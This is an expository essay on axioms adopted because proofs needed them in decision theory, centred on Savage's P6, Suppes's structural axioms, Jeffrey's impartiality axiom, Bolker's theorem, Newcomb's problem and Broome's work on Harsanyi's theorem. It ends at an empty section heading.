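# Axioms adopted because a proof needed them, in decision theory and AI safety theory

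## What a condition does in a theorem, and how it can be justified

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. Much of the field consists of theorems, which typically derive a conclusion from conditions on the agent's preferences or on the situation in which it chooses. The most famous conclusion is that a rational agent acts as if it were maximizing the average value of its outcomes. Researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) use similar theorems to show that a system has some desirable property if it and its surroundings meet stated conditions. Authors defend some of these conditions as requirements on every rational agent. They adopt others because the proof needs them, with no separate reason to think that they hold. Since a theorem applies only where its conditions are true, anyone who uses the result has to ask what supports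 the conditions adopted for the proof.

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

These theorems start from a preference relation, which records how an agent compares options two at a time. An agent weakly prefers B to A if it finds B at least as good as A. If it also finds A at least as good as B, it is indifferent between them; otherwise it strictly prefers B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, when there are finitely many options, numbers called utilities can represent the agent's preferences if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive means that if it weakly prefers B to A and C to B, it also weakly prefers C to A. These utilities represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2 and 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 2 and 300.

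Theorists use lotteries to measure how much better one option is than another. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok. A theorist offers the traveller a lottery that gives a trip to Cardiff with probability *p* and a trip to Amsterdam otherwise, and raises *p* until the traveller finds the lottery exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam has 0 and Cardiff has 1. This is also the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

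The procedure takes for granted that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced that presumption with conditions on preferences alone. In the encyclopedia's version there are four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
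- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Such results are called representation theorems because the numbers represent the preferences, and they do not imply that the agent calculates anything.

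Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory that does not. In Savage's theory, the world may be in any of several states, an act assigns an outcome to every state, and the agent has preferences among acts. Savage derived a utility function and a unique probability function from conditions on those preferences, and the probability function is interpreted as the agent's degrees of belief.

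The value of such a theorem is disputed. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, describe representation theorems as equivalence results whose value lies in persuasion. People may resist the advice to maximize a number, especially where emotions are at stake, but readily agree that their preferences should be complete and transitive. The theorem then shows them that what they have agreed to commits them to the advice. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, deny that the theorems can justify expected-utility maximization. Even if Gilboa and colleagues are right, a theorem can persuade only someone who accepts every condition, including those that do not look like advice.

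### Axioms of rationality and structural axioms

The philosopher Patrick Suppes separated the two sorts in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making* (1956). He imagined a distributor of bread who must order 700, 800 or 900 loaves the evening before delivery, without knowing whether it will rain. Ordering 700 loaves earns $21 in any weather. Ordering 800 earns $19 in rain and $24 in fair weather, and ordering 900 earns $17 in rain and $26.50 in fair weather. Suppes's own axiom system requires that for any two decisions there is a third whose consequence in every state is halfway between theirs. If we treat profit as utility, the decision halfway between ordering 700 and 900 loaves would earn $19 in rain and $23.75 in fair weather. None of the three orders earns exactly that, although ordering 800 loaves comes close. The axiom also applies to each new halfway decision,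 so it requires infinitely many.

Suppes was reluctant to call the distributor irrational for having too few decisions available. He preferred to say that the theory does not apply to the distributor's situation. He therefore classed the halfway condition as a structure axiom, which limits the situations a theory covers, rather than a rationality axiom such as transitivity, which any reflective person should satisfy.

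*Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability* (Suppes, 1960) gives an exact test for separating rationality axioms from structural ones. It defines an axiom as pure if, whenever the axiom holds for a set of options, it also holds for every subset. Transitivity passes this test because a transitive ranking stays transitive when options are removed, but the halfway axiom doesn't, because it fails when the midpoint is removed from a set of decisions. The test depends only on an axiom's logical form, so completeness also passes, even though many philosophers deny that rationality requires it. Suppes also found some axioms hard to sort in practice. He counted one axiom, which rules out infinitely large gaps in value, as a rationality axiom when it was used alongside the halfway axiom, but would have counted it as structural otherwise.

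Conditions can also be sorted by whether the conclusion implies them. If an agent ranks acts by expected utility, its preferences must be transitive, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Anyone who rejects transitivity must therefore reject the conclusion too, however it was proved. Ranking acts by expected utility does not imply Savage's sixth postulate, P6. If an agent prefers act *g* to act *f*, P6 requires that the states can be divided into finitely many pieces, each so small that replacing the outcome of either act on any single piece with any outcome, however good or bad, leaves *g* preferred. In effect, every event must be endlessly divisible into less probable ones.

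An agent cares only about expected dollars and is uncertain only about one roll of a fair die, so there are six states. Act *f* pays $1 whatever the die shows and *g* pays $2, so the agent prefers *g*. Now suppose *f* is changed to pay $100 on one piece of some division of the states. The smallest possible piece is a single face, with probability 1/6, so the changed act is worth at least 5/6 × $1 + 1/6 × $100, or $17.50, and the agent prefers it to *g*. P6 requires some division under which the original preference would survive such a change, and here there is none. P6 therefore fails even though the agent maximizes expected utility, because the six states cannot be divided finely enough.

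Savage defended P6 by saying that it needs only a coin which the agent believes to be fair for any finite run of tosses. Adding five tosses to the die gives 192 equally likely states, and a $100 prize on one of them raises the value of *f* only to about $1.52, still below the value of *g*. Larger prizes need longer runs, so no fixed number of tosses is enough for all cases. Suppes, who in the later paper called such a random mechanism "a patent deus ex machina", had two replies. The first was that if the coin has no bearing on the weather, it is misleading to build the states of a bread distributor's problem around it. The second was that a theorist who admits repeated tosses might as well introduce numerical probabilities directly and drop the strong structural axioms.

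Keeping only the pure axioms is difficult even in nearly the simplest case, which Suppes examined, with two equally likely states. Here one act is at least as good as another when the sum of its two utilities is at least as large, *u*(*a*) + *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) + *u*(*d*). This can be rearranged as a comparison of differences, *u*(*a*) − *u*(*c*) ≥ *u*(*d*) − *u*(*b*). The goal is a list of conditions that such comparisons satisfy exactly when some utility function fits them. The logician Dana Scott and Suppes proved that, even for finite sets of outcomes, no finite list of axioms in first-order logic is enough if none of the axioms asserts that something exists. They then hoped that an infinite list would work, until Robert McNaughton produced a set of 22 elements that satisfied its main schema but had no numerical representation. Structural axioms avoid this obstacle by assuming a rich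 supply of acts, outcomes or states, so that a handful of conditions is enough for the proof.

According to Baccelli and Mongin's *Choice-based cardinal utility* (2016), Suppes complained that the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage systems assume unrealistically large sets of options, and he preferred finite sets even at the expense of elegance and generality. With the philosopher Donald Davidson, he built a finite theory by requiring that all outcomes be equally spaced in utility. This requirement was manageable in some laboratory experiments, but Suppes conceded that it was not realistic in general. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also has a structural requirement that the set of lotteries contain every mixture of its members. This requirement is easy to overlook because it is not among the four conditions.

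### Grounds for accepting a condition

The oldest justification for a condition is self-evidence, which means that understanding the condition is enough to see that it must hold. Some philosophers defend transitivity this way, as part of what "better than" means. Self-evidence has a mixed record in mathematics. Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, recalls that mathematicians once found it obvious that every property determines a set, which is false. She adds that set theorists now consider candidate axioms that even their supporters don't find obvious.

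A condition can also be justified by the harm that comes to an agent who violates it. The standard argument of this type is the money pump. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, it is willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then to give up C and a small sum to get A back. It ends up with what it had at the start, minus the money. The argument needs the further premise that an agent who finds one thing at least as good as another should be willing to swap the second for the first. It also doesn't support structural conditions. The die roller who violates P6, for example, ranks every holding by a single number and accepts no trade that lowers it, so no series of trades can bring the roller back to the starting point with less money.

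A condition can also be supported by its consequences. Bertrand Russell described this approach in 1907 as the "regressive method". He wrote that we tend to believe the premises of mathematics "because we can see that their consequences are true", much as a physicist believes a law because it yields the observations (quoted in Heron, *Set-theoretic justification and the theoretical virtues*). The logician Kurt Gödel took up the idea in the 1940s, holding that an axiom with no intrinsic necessity may still be judged probably true because of its success. Philosophers of mathematics now call this extrinsic justification. Intrinsic justification appeals instead to self-evidence or to the concept of a set. Maddy has since gone further and suggested that intrinsic considerations are valuable only insofar as they accompany extrinsic benefits.

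The first list of axioms for set theory came out of a proof. In 1883 Georg Cantor declared it a law of thought that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that each non-empty part has a first member. Other mathematicians did not find this obvious. Ernst Zermelo proved it in 1904 using the axiom of choice, which allows picking one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. The proof caused an uproar, and in 1908 Zermelo listed the assumptions it required and proposed them as a foundation. On Maddy's reading, he did this to secure the theorem, not to escape the paradoxes of set theory. Zermelo also argued for the axiom of choice itself. He said that science needed it and that mathematicians had long used it without noticing, which suggested that they found it evident. Three of its harshest French critics turned out to have relied on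 it themselves.

Extrinsic justification has its own difficulties. Heron objects that nobody has an account of what it is for an axiom to explain the results derived from it, and argues that judgments about which axiom does better depend partly on who is judging. A more immediate problem in decision theory is that Russell's method starts from consequences people already accept, such as the truths of arithmetic, whereas a representation theorem is often used to support a conclusion people doubt, namely that rational agents maximize expected utility. Someone who accepts a condition because it delivers this conclusion cannot then offer the theorem as a reason to believe the conclusion. The theorem may still organize a view they hold on other grounds.

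The last way to justify a condition is by convenience. Set theorists commonly adopt the axiom of foundation, which excludes sets with infinite descending chains of members, because no branch of mathematics needs such sets. In 1917 Dmitry Mirimanoff defined the sets without such chains. He suggested that restricting attention to them was a good working method, not that no others exist. Convenience gives a reason to study the cases where a condition holds, but it does not show how common those cases are.

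### Conditions that proofs produce

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described how a proof can generate the conditions under which its theorem holds. The main case in Lakatos (1963), *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, is the conjecture that every polyhedron satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where the letters stand for the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A proof due to Augustin-Louis Cauchy begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its interior cannot be flattened this way, and its 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces give 4. One could give up the conjecture, or refuse to count the hollow cube as a polyhedron. Lakatos favoured "lemma-incorporation", which makes the failed step a condition of the theorem, so that the theorem covers only polyhedra that can be flattened once a face is removed. A cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle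 of one face meets this condition, but its 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces give 3. Here the proof fails at a later step, which draws diagonals across the faces and counts one new face for each. A line from the inner to the outer edge of the ring-shaped face around the small cube does not divide that face, so the theorem needs a second condition, that no face has a hole in it. Sometimes a counterexample violates no stated premise. The philosopher Gregory Currie explains that there must then be a hidden lemma, which also becomes a condition of the theorem once someone states it.

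Many textbook concepts began this way. One example in Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* is uniform convergence. Cauchy had argued that a limit of continuous functions is continuous. The functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on, between 0 and 1, are a counterexample, since their limit is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it is 1. Philipp Seidel analysed the proof and found that it had assumed, without saying so, that the functions approach their limit at a common pace across the whole interval. No one objects to this condition on the grounds that it was introduced because a proof needed it.

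A condition adopted because a proof needed it may still be true, and it may mark an important class of cases. It may also be an accident of one proof, which a better proof would avoid. A mathematician can check whether a sequence converges uniformly before applying a theorem that requires it. Many conditions in decision theory are much harder to check, because they concern what an agent would prefer among infinitely many acts, most of which it will never face. It is tempting to treat these conditions as requirements of rationality instead.

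Three tests help to decide whether a condition is proof-driven. The plainest is whether the author says so. Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1965 that an axiom of impartiality was there "because we need it". Suppes was nearly as frank when he called one of his own axioms a "blemish", and said of another that the theorem might be provable without it but that he had not found such a proof. The second test is whether the condition serves one identifiable step, so that a reader can point to the line of the proof that fails without it. This is weak evidence alone, since proofs use transitivity at identifiable steps too. The third is whether the condition came without an independent argument that it holds. This test relies only on what authors published, and they may have had reasons they did not publish.

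Savage's P6 is an example of a partial fit. The first five postulates rank events from less to more likely, but they do not guarantee that numerical probabilities fit the ranking. P6 provides that guarantee, so it meets the second test. It fails the third because Savage did offer an argument for it, the one about the coin, whether or not that argument is convincing.

Several kinds of evidence can bear on a condition after it has been adopted. Analyzing the proof shows what the condition does there, but not whether it is true. Later theorems may reach the same conclusion from weaker conditions, which shows that the original wasn't needed, or may show how much of the conclusion holds without it. Arguments devised later can supply support that the condition lacked at first, and they are no weaker for coming later. If a condition has consequences that its own proponents find unacceptable, that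 is a reason to doubt it, though another assumption in the derivation may be at fault. Theorists can also make small changes to the model's assumptions, one at a time, to see whether the result still holds. Experiments measure whether people or AI systems satisfy a condition, which settles little about whether they should. For software and hardware that engineers have proved correct, records of use can also show whether failures came from the proof itself or from its assumptions about the outside world.

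## The impartiality axiom in Jeffrey's decision theory, examined through its proof

Jeffrey's impartiality axiom is an unusually clear case of an axiom adopted because a proof needed it, because Jeffrey said that this was why he included it. It is part of the theory of rational choice in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. Others have since worked out exactly what the axiom adds to the proof, and have found that it excludes preferences that many decision theorists consider rational.

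### Preferences among propositions

Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". To prefer one proposition to another is, roughly, to prefer learning that it is true. Acts are propositions too, namely those that the agent can make true. Each proposition has a probability and a utility, which Jeffrey called its desirability. When A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of theirs, weighted by probability:

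des(A or B) = [prob(A) × des(A) + prob(B) × des(B)] / [prob(A) + prob(B)]

Suppose a swim without cramp has desirability 10, a swim with cramp has desirability −20, and the agent thinks that one swim in ten ends in cramp. The swim then has desirability 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. A swim with cramp divides into swims that end in drowning and swims that don't, and these divide further without end. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that the theory therefore has no final outcomes whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs. Jeffrey thought his theory's main advantage was that it needs no artificial gambles. In Savage's theory, the agent must rank acts such as one that brings fine weather if a coin lands heads, although no coin can affect the weather.

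Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the axioms from the book's second edition of 1983. In plainer words they are:

- Richness: the propositions include the negation of each member and the disjunction ("or") of any collection of members, and every proposition that could be true divides into more specific ones.
- Ordering: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
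- Continuity: if a chain of propositions, each implying the next, has a limit that lies between A and B in the ranking, then from some point on the members of the chain lie between A and B too.
- Averaging: if A and B cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is exactly as good as each.
- Impartiality: let A and B be equally good and incompatible. Suppose that for some C, incompatible with both and either better or worse than both, "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C". Then "A or D" is exactly as good as "B or D" for every D incompatible with both.

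If an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms, there are probability and desirability functions that obey the weighted-average formula and rank propositions as the agent does. This is Bolker's existence theorem. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the underlying result in his doctoral dissertation and published it in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). Jeffrey acknowledged in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that the theorem came before his book and made it possible. Bolker recalls in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that he first studied rankings that satisfy averaging because he hoped to prove theorems about the mathematics of quantum mechanics.

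### Impartiality as a test of equal probability

The theorem has to recover probabilities from preferences alone, and impartiality makes one method reliable. Let A and B each have desirability 1 and probability 0.2, and let C have desirability 4 and probability 0.1. Then "A or C" has desirability (0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.3 = 2, and so does "B or C". If B's probability were only 0.1, "B or C" would have desirability (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.2 = 2.5, because a less probable B lowers the average less. So an observer who knows only the agent's ranking can test whether two equally good propositions are equally probable by joining each to C and checking whether the agent still ranks the results equally.

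The axiom requires every choice of C to give the same verdict, as it does in the example. If the observer instead uses a bad proposition D, with desirability −2 and probability 0.1, and A and B each have probability 0.2, then "A or D" and "B or D" both have desirability 0.

Jeffrey said that he needed the impartiality axiom and that it was "justified by our antecedent belief in the plausibility of the result" he meant to deduce from it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He did not present it as self-evident. His justification uses Russell's regressive method, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts the weighted-average formula.

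### What the axiom adds to the proof

Bolker's later analysis separates the work of impartiality from that of the other axioms. It uses what Bolker named the jeffrey function. Write value(A) for the probability of A times its desirability. Then for any number *x*,

jeffrey(*x*, A) = *x* × prob(A) − value(A)

This function is zero exactly when *x* is the desirability of A. With the numbers above, it is 0.2*x* − 0.2 for A and 0.1*x* − 0.4 for C. Adding them gives 0.3*x* − 0.6 for "A or C", which is zero at *x* = 2, the desirability found earlier.

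The function has two properties. For a fixed *x*, it adds up over incompatible propositions. For a fixed proposition, it increases with *x* and is zero at just one point. If we score each proposition by the point where a function with these properties is zero, the resulting ranking satisfies averaging. Bolker proved the converse, that every ranking satisfying averaging and some continuity assumptions can be reproduced from the zeros of such a function. So numerical scores are available without impartiality, but the function may not have the special form of *x* times a probability minus a value.

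In one example of a ranking without that form, each proposition has three numbers (*a*, *p*, *v*) that add up over incompatible propositions, and its score is the root *x* of *ax*³ + *px* = *v*. When *a* is zero the score is *v*/*p*, as in Jeffrey's theory with *p* as the probability. (One value of *p* below is larger than 1, but dividing all the numbers by the same total would leave every score unchanged.) Let A be (1, 1, 2) and B be (0, 3.365, 3.365), which both have a score of 1. Each can be joined to C = (0, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, or to D = (0, 1, 2), which has a score of 2.

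| Proposition | Equation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A or C | *x*³ + 2*x* = 2 | 0.771 |
| B or C | 4.365*x* = 3.365 | 0.771 |
| A or D | *x*³ + 2*x* = 4 | 1.180 |
| B or D | 4.365*x* = 5.365 | 1.229 |

A and B are equally probable according to the test with C but not according to the test with D. Averaging still holds, because every disjunction has a score between those of its parts.

Each proposition can be thought of as a spring that resists being moved from its own score, with resistance *ax*³ + *px* − *v* at *x*. When C pulls the score down to 0.771, A and B resist equally. When D pulls it up to 1.180, A's resistance is about 0.82 and B's only about 0.60, so D moves B further. In Jeffrey's theory the resistance is always proportional to the distance moved, with the probability as the constant. Impartiality excludes propositions that are stiffer in one direction than in the other, because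 no single number could serve as their weight.

Bolker states the same point geometrically. Each value of *x* gives one function on propositions, and the span of these functions is the set of all sums of their multiples. The span has two dimensions in Jeffrey's theory, where every function is a combination of probability and value, and three in the cubic example, where the functions are combinations of *a*, *p* and *v*. Bolker proved that, given the other axioms, a ranking is impartial if and only if the span is two-dimensional.

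No better proof could do without impartiality, because the weighted-average formula implies it. Any set of axioms that yields the formula must therefore imply impartiality too. Savage's P6 is different, since an agent can violate it while maximizing expected utility. Dropping impartiality means giving up the formula, and what would replace the formula is an open question. In *The Logic of Decision*, slides for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, without which mathematicians developed other consistent geometries. Bolker asked the audience how much decision theory is possible on weaker assumptions, and whether anyone could find interesting rankings with a three-dimensional span.

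### An explanation that presupposes the conclusion

The fact that a conclusion implies a condition is no reason to accept either of them. The encyclopedia does argue that any reasonable person will satisfy impartiality. Suppose you find A and B equally good and C better than both, and you are indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Then you must think A and B equally probable. Otherwise you would prefer the disjunction containing the less probable of A and B, since it gives you a better chance of C. But if A and B are equally probable, you should also be indifferent when some other D replaces C.

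Broome had already objected to explaining the axiom in this way. The test identifies propositions of equal probability only because the utility of a disjunction is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts, which is itself part of expected-utility theory. Broome finds it unsatisfactory to use the theory to explain an axiom from which the theory is supposed to follow.

Broome adds that Savage's fourth postulate is in the same position. Savage determines which of two events an agent considers more probable by asking which one the agent would rather bet on to win a prize. The postulate requires the answer to be the same for every prize, so someone who would rather bet on rain than on a home win when the prize is $10 must also prefer to bet on rain when it is $1,000. The usual justification is that betting on the more probable event has a higher expected utility whatever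 the prize, which again takes expected utility for granted. Broome concludes that impartiality and Savage's postulate are equally unsatisfactory. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers Savage's theory because of this problem with impartiality, but it leaves both axioms without independent support.

The encyclopedia's argument may not need the whole of expected-utility theory. It needs the agent to have probabilities and to be indifferent to swapping one proposition for another that is equally good and equally probable, whatever they are joined to. The second premise is a version of independence, since "A or D" and "B or D" then mix A and B with the same third thing in the same proportion. Broome counts it in the theory's favour that the much-criticized independence axiom is not on its list and that averaging is far weaker. The cubic example satisfies averaging but not the swapping premise,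 so impartiality brings this part of independence back in. Bolker's slides similarly describe the impartiality axiom as a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

### Newcomb's problem

Armendt found that impartiality also favors one side of a dispute about rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted the agent would take both.

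Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that utility is proportional to money. Given that the agent takes one box, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Jeffrey's formula therefore ranks taking one box higher. Evidential decision theory is the view that agents should choose by this formula. Causal decision theorists reply that the choice cannot change what is already in the box, and that taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor forecast. They hold that an act's value depends on what it is likely to cause, not on what it is evidence for.

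Armendt, who defends the causal theory, reasoned that a causal decision theorist's preferences must violate one of Jeffrey's axioms, and set out to find which. The usual elements of the problem contain too few pairs of equally good propositions for the test, so he added a windfall. The agent might find $1,000 in the street tomorrow, which is very unlikely and has no connection with the choice or the forecast. Four propositions are then enough:

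- G: the predictor forecast one box, the agent takes both, and there is no windfall. The agent gets $1,001,000.
- H: the predictor forecast one box, the agent takes one, and there is a windfall. The agent also gets $1,001,000.
- E: the predictor forecast both boxes, so the opaque box is empty.
- N: the predictor forecast one box, the agent takes one, and there is no windfall. The agent gets $1,000,000.

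G and H are incompatible and equally good. Armendt first tests them with E, which is much worse than either, and sees no reason to doubt that the agent is indifferent between "G or E" and "H or E". On one common version of the causal theory, the agent evaluates each disjunction under each possible forecast and weights the results by the forecasts' present probabilities. If the forecast was one box, both disjunctions are worth $1,001,000. If it was both boxes, each amounts to E. The same weights apply to both disjunctions, so their total values are equal.

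He then tests G and H with N. "G or N" means that the forecast is one-box and there is no windfall, so the agent may still gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. "H or N" means that the forecast is one-box and the agent takes one box, so the agent may still gain an extra $1,000 from the windfall. Suppose that, given a one-box forecast, the chance of taking both boxes is 1 in 100, and that the chance of the windfall is 1 in 1,000. Then "G or N" is worth $1,000,010 and "H or N" is worth $1,000,001. The agent prefers the first, so the two tests disagree and impartiality fails.

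Someone who ranks propositions by Jeffrey's formula avoids the violation at the first test. With these numbers G is about ten times as probable as H, so "G or E" is the better news and the agent isn't indifferent. Critics could question the same step for the causal agent, because nobody can choose to do "G or E", and a causal theorist might decline to rank such propositions by causal value. If the ranking does cover them, the violation also arises outside Newcomb's problem. Armendt shows how to build the same example for other cases where the two theories disagree, including a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike.

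Defenders of evidential decision theory such as Ellery Eells deny that the theories disagree. On their view, an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires gains no further evidence about the forecast from the act, so Jeffrey's formula also favours taking both boxes. The preferences of a rational agent would then satisfy impartiality. Armendt answers with a case from Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners might each slip and do the opposite of what they chose. Their slips are correlated, although neither causes the other. A prisoner's slips don't come from beliefs and desires, so self-knowledge cannot remove this correlation.

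Broome responds instead by separating deciding from valuing. In one of his examples, you and your twin each get 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If your twin does as you do nine times in ten, Jeffrey's formula gives acting nicely an expected payoff of 4.5 and acting nastily 1.6. Broome accepts that a self-interested person should act nastily, since that gives a higher payoff whatever the twin does. But it would still be better for you, in a natural sense, if you acted nicely, and you would be glad to learn that you were going to. On this reading, Jeffrey's theory describes how good things would be, and impartiality is a condition on such judgments. If Broome is right, Armendt's example doesn't refute the axiom, but does show that it cannot be a requirement on every kind of rational preference.

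### Joyce's defence of Bolker's theorem

The philosopher James Joyce is also a causal decision theorist, yet his *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000) calls Bolker's theorem the "gold standard" among representation theorems. One reason, given in his *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999), is that the theorem's conclusion implies all of its axioms except two structural ones, completeness and endless divisibility. Joyce thinks even these two are plausible if they require only that an agent's preferences could be extended to satisfy them. The theorem also avoids prospects that a reasonable agent might consider impossible. Armendt's own earlier foundation for causal decision theory includes such prospects, because it relies on a theory by Peter Fishburn in which, for any good or bad event, some act must be able to offset it. In Joyce's example, some act would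 have to make a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life within five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity.

Joyce's other reason for keeping Jeffrey's formula is that it gives the same answer however we divide up the possibilities. The swim has the same desirability whether we split it by cramp or by weather. Savage's formula is sure to be correct only if the outcomes specify everything the agent cares about, and people rarely frame decisions in that much detail. Joyce therefore changes only the probabilities that go into Jeffrey's formula. To evaluate an act, the agent supposes that it performs the act and applies the formula to its beliefs under that supposition. For an evidential theorist, the agent revises its beliefs as if it had learned that it performs the act, while for a causal theorist it considers what would happen if it did. Jeffrey's axioms then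 apply to the agent's preferences under each supposition. Armendt's example doesn't arise within any one of these rankings, because G and H involve different acts. Causal decision theory can therefore keep impartiality by restricting it to rankings under a single supposition, but Joyce's approach adds no new argument that those rankings must satisfy it.

Many economists and philosophers object to a different feature of the theorem, that preferences don't determine a unique probability function. Suppose X has desirability 1 and probability 0.3, Y has desirability −0.75 and probability 0.4, the remaining possibilities, R, have desirability 0 and probability 0.3, and no proposition has a desirability above 1 or below −1. Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows us to multiply each probability by 1 + *c* × des, for any *c* that keeps this factor safely above zero, if we adjust the desirabilities to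 match. With *c* = 0.5, the probabilities of X, Y and R become 0.45, 0.25 and 0.3, and their desirabilities become 1, −1.8 and 0. Every proposition keeps its place in the ranking ("X or Y", for instance, still has desirability 0), but X, which was less probable than Y, is now more probable.

Impartiality does not rule out the rescaling, because its test compares only equally good propositions, and the rescaling multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. In Bolker's geometry, the candidates for a probability function are the members of the span that are positive for every proposition. The probability function is unique when all the candidates are multiples of one another, which happens when desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Otherwise there is a range of candidates.

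Joyce replies that rival theories get unique probabilities only by assuming implausibly rich sets of prospects. He says Richard Bradley's extension of Jeffrey's theory to conditional propositions assumes that for any X and Y there is some Z such that the agent is indifferent between X and "Y and Z". Joyce prefers to treat beliefs as a separate starting point. If an agent's comparisons of probability obey their own axioms and fit its preferences in the right way, exactly one probability function suits both. The main condition linking the two resembles impartiality. Suppose X is at least as good as Y, and Z is better than both. If "X or Z" is still worse than "Y or Z", then X must have more weight relative to Z than Y does, so the agent must be at least as confident of X as of Y.

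This approach abandons the attempt to derive the laws of probability from conditions on preference alone, which Joyce thinks was misguided anyway. He argues that even a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can think some events unlikely. However, the linking condition supplements Jeffrey's axioms without replacing any, so the original impartiality axiom is still needed.

### Harsanyi's theorem needs further assumptions

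The looseness of the probabilities matters when theorists use Jeffrey's framework to prove other results. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem linking expected utility to utilitarianism. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory and that society's preferences do too. It also assumes the Pareto condition, by which society is indifferent when everyone is, and prefers A to B when someone does and everyone else finds A at least as good. It follows that society ranks options by a sum of individual utilities. Broome wanted to know whether this holds in Jeffrey's framework, and found that the proof required two further assumptions:

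- Independence between people: for any person and any proposition, there is another proposition that is just as good or bad for that person and that leaves everyone else indifferent, in the sense that they rank it with a proposition that is certain to be true.
- Unboundedness: everyone's utilities extend without limit both upwards and downwards.

Broome's first counterexample satisfies independence between people but not unboundedness. Two people agree that four possibilities are equally probable, but society's preferences correspond to different probabilities.

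| Possibility | First person's utility | Second person's utility | Society's utility | Probability for each person | Probability for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Society's utility is the average of the two people's utilities for each of the four possibilities, but not for disjunctions of them. "1 or 2" has utility −1 for the first person, 0 for the second and −2/3 for society. "3 or 4" has utility 1 for the first person, 0 for the second and 2/5 for society. The Pareto condition still holds, because society's utility always rises when one person's rises and the other's stays the same. But Broome shows that no permitted rescaling turns society's utility into a sum of the two people's utilities.

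His second counterexample has unbounded utilities but lacks independence between people. The two people disagree about probabilities, and because their utilities are unbounded, no rescaling can make their probabilities agree. Society's preferences can still satisfy Jeffrey's axioms and the Pareto condition, but they cannot be utilitarian.

The counterexamples show that neither assumption is enough without the other. But Broome says Harsanyi's conclusion doesn't require these particular assumptions. If everyone's probabilities agree with society's, a much weaker independence condition is enough. From his work on the proof and the counterexamples, he doubts that other weaker conditions would be simple and general enough to be interesting.

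He also does not claim that the two assumptions, independence between people and unbounded preferences, are likely to be true. Nearly everyone ranks nuclear war close to the bottom, but independence requires something that is just as bad for one person and that everyone else is indifferent to. Unbounded preferences are hard even to describe in this theory, and it would be a large coincidence if everybody had them.

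Broome expected the wider choice of utility functions in Jeffrey's framework to make a utilitarian sum easier to find, and was surprised that it made this harder. Other versions of expected-utility theory allow a narrower choice because they assume preferences over every gamble a theorist can construct, including causally impossible ones. He suspects that Harsanyi's theorem may hold in those versions only because they require society's preferences to satisfy the axioms and the Pareto condition even for impossible gambles.

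## Independence, continuity and constant acts, examined through later theorems

Neither Jeffrey's list of axioms nor the list in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book includes independence, although von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof depends on it. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) reconstructs from papers, letters and conversations how others found it. Later theorems also changed how theorists see continuity, which many had considered harmless, and Savage's assumption that any outcome could occur in any state of the world.

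### The axiom missing from the 1944 list

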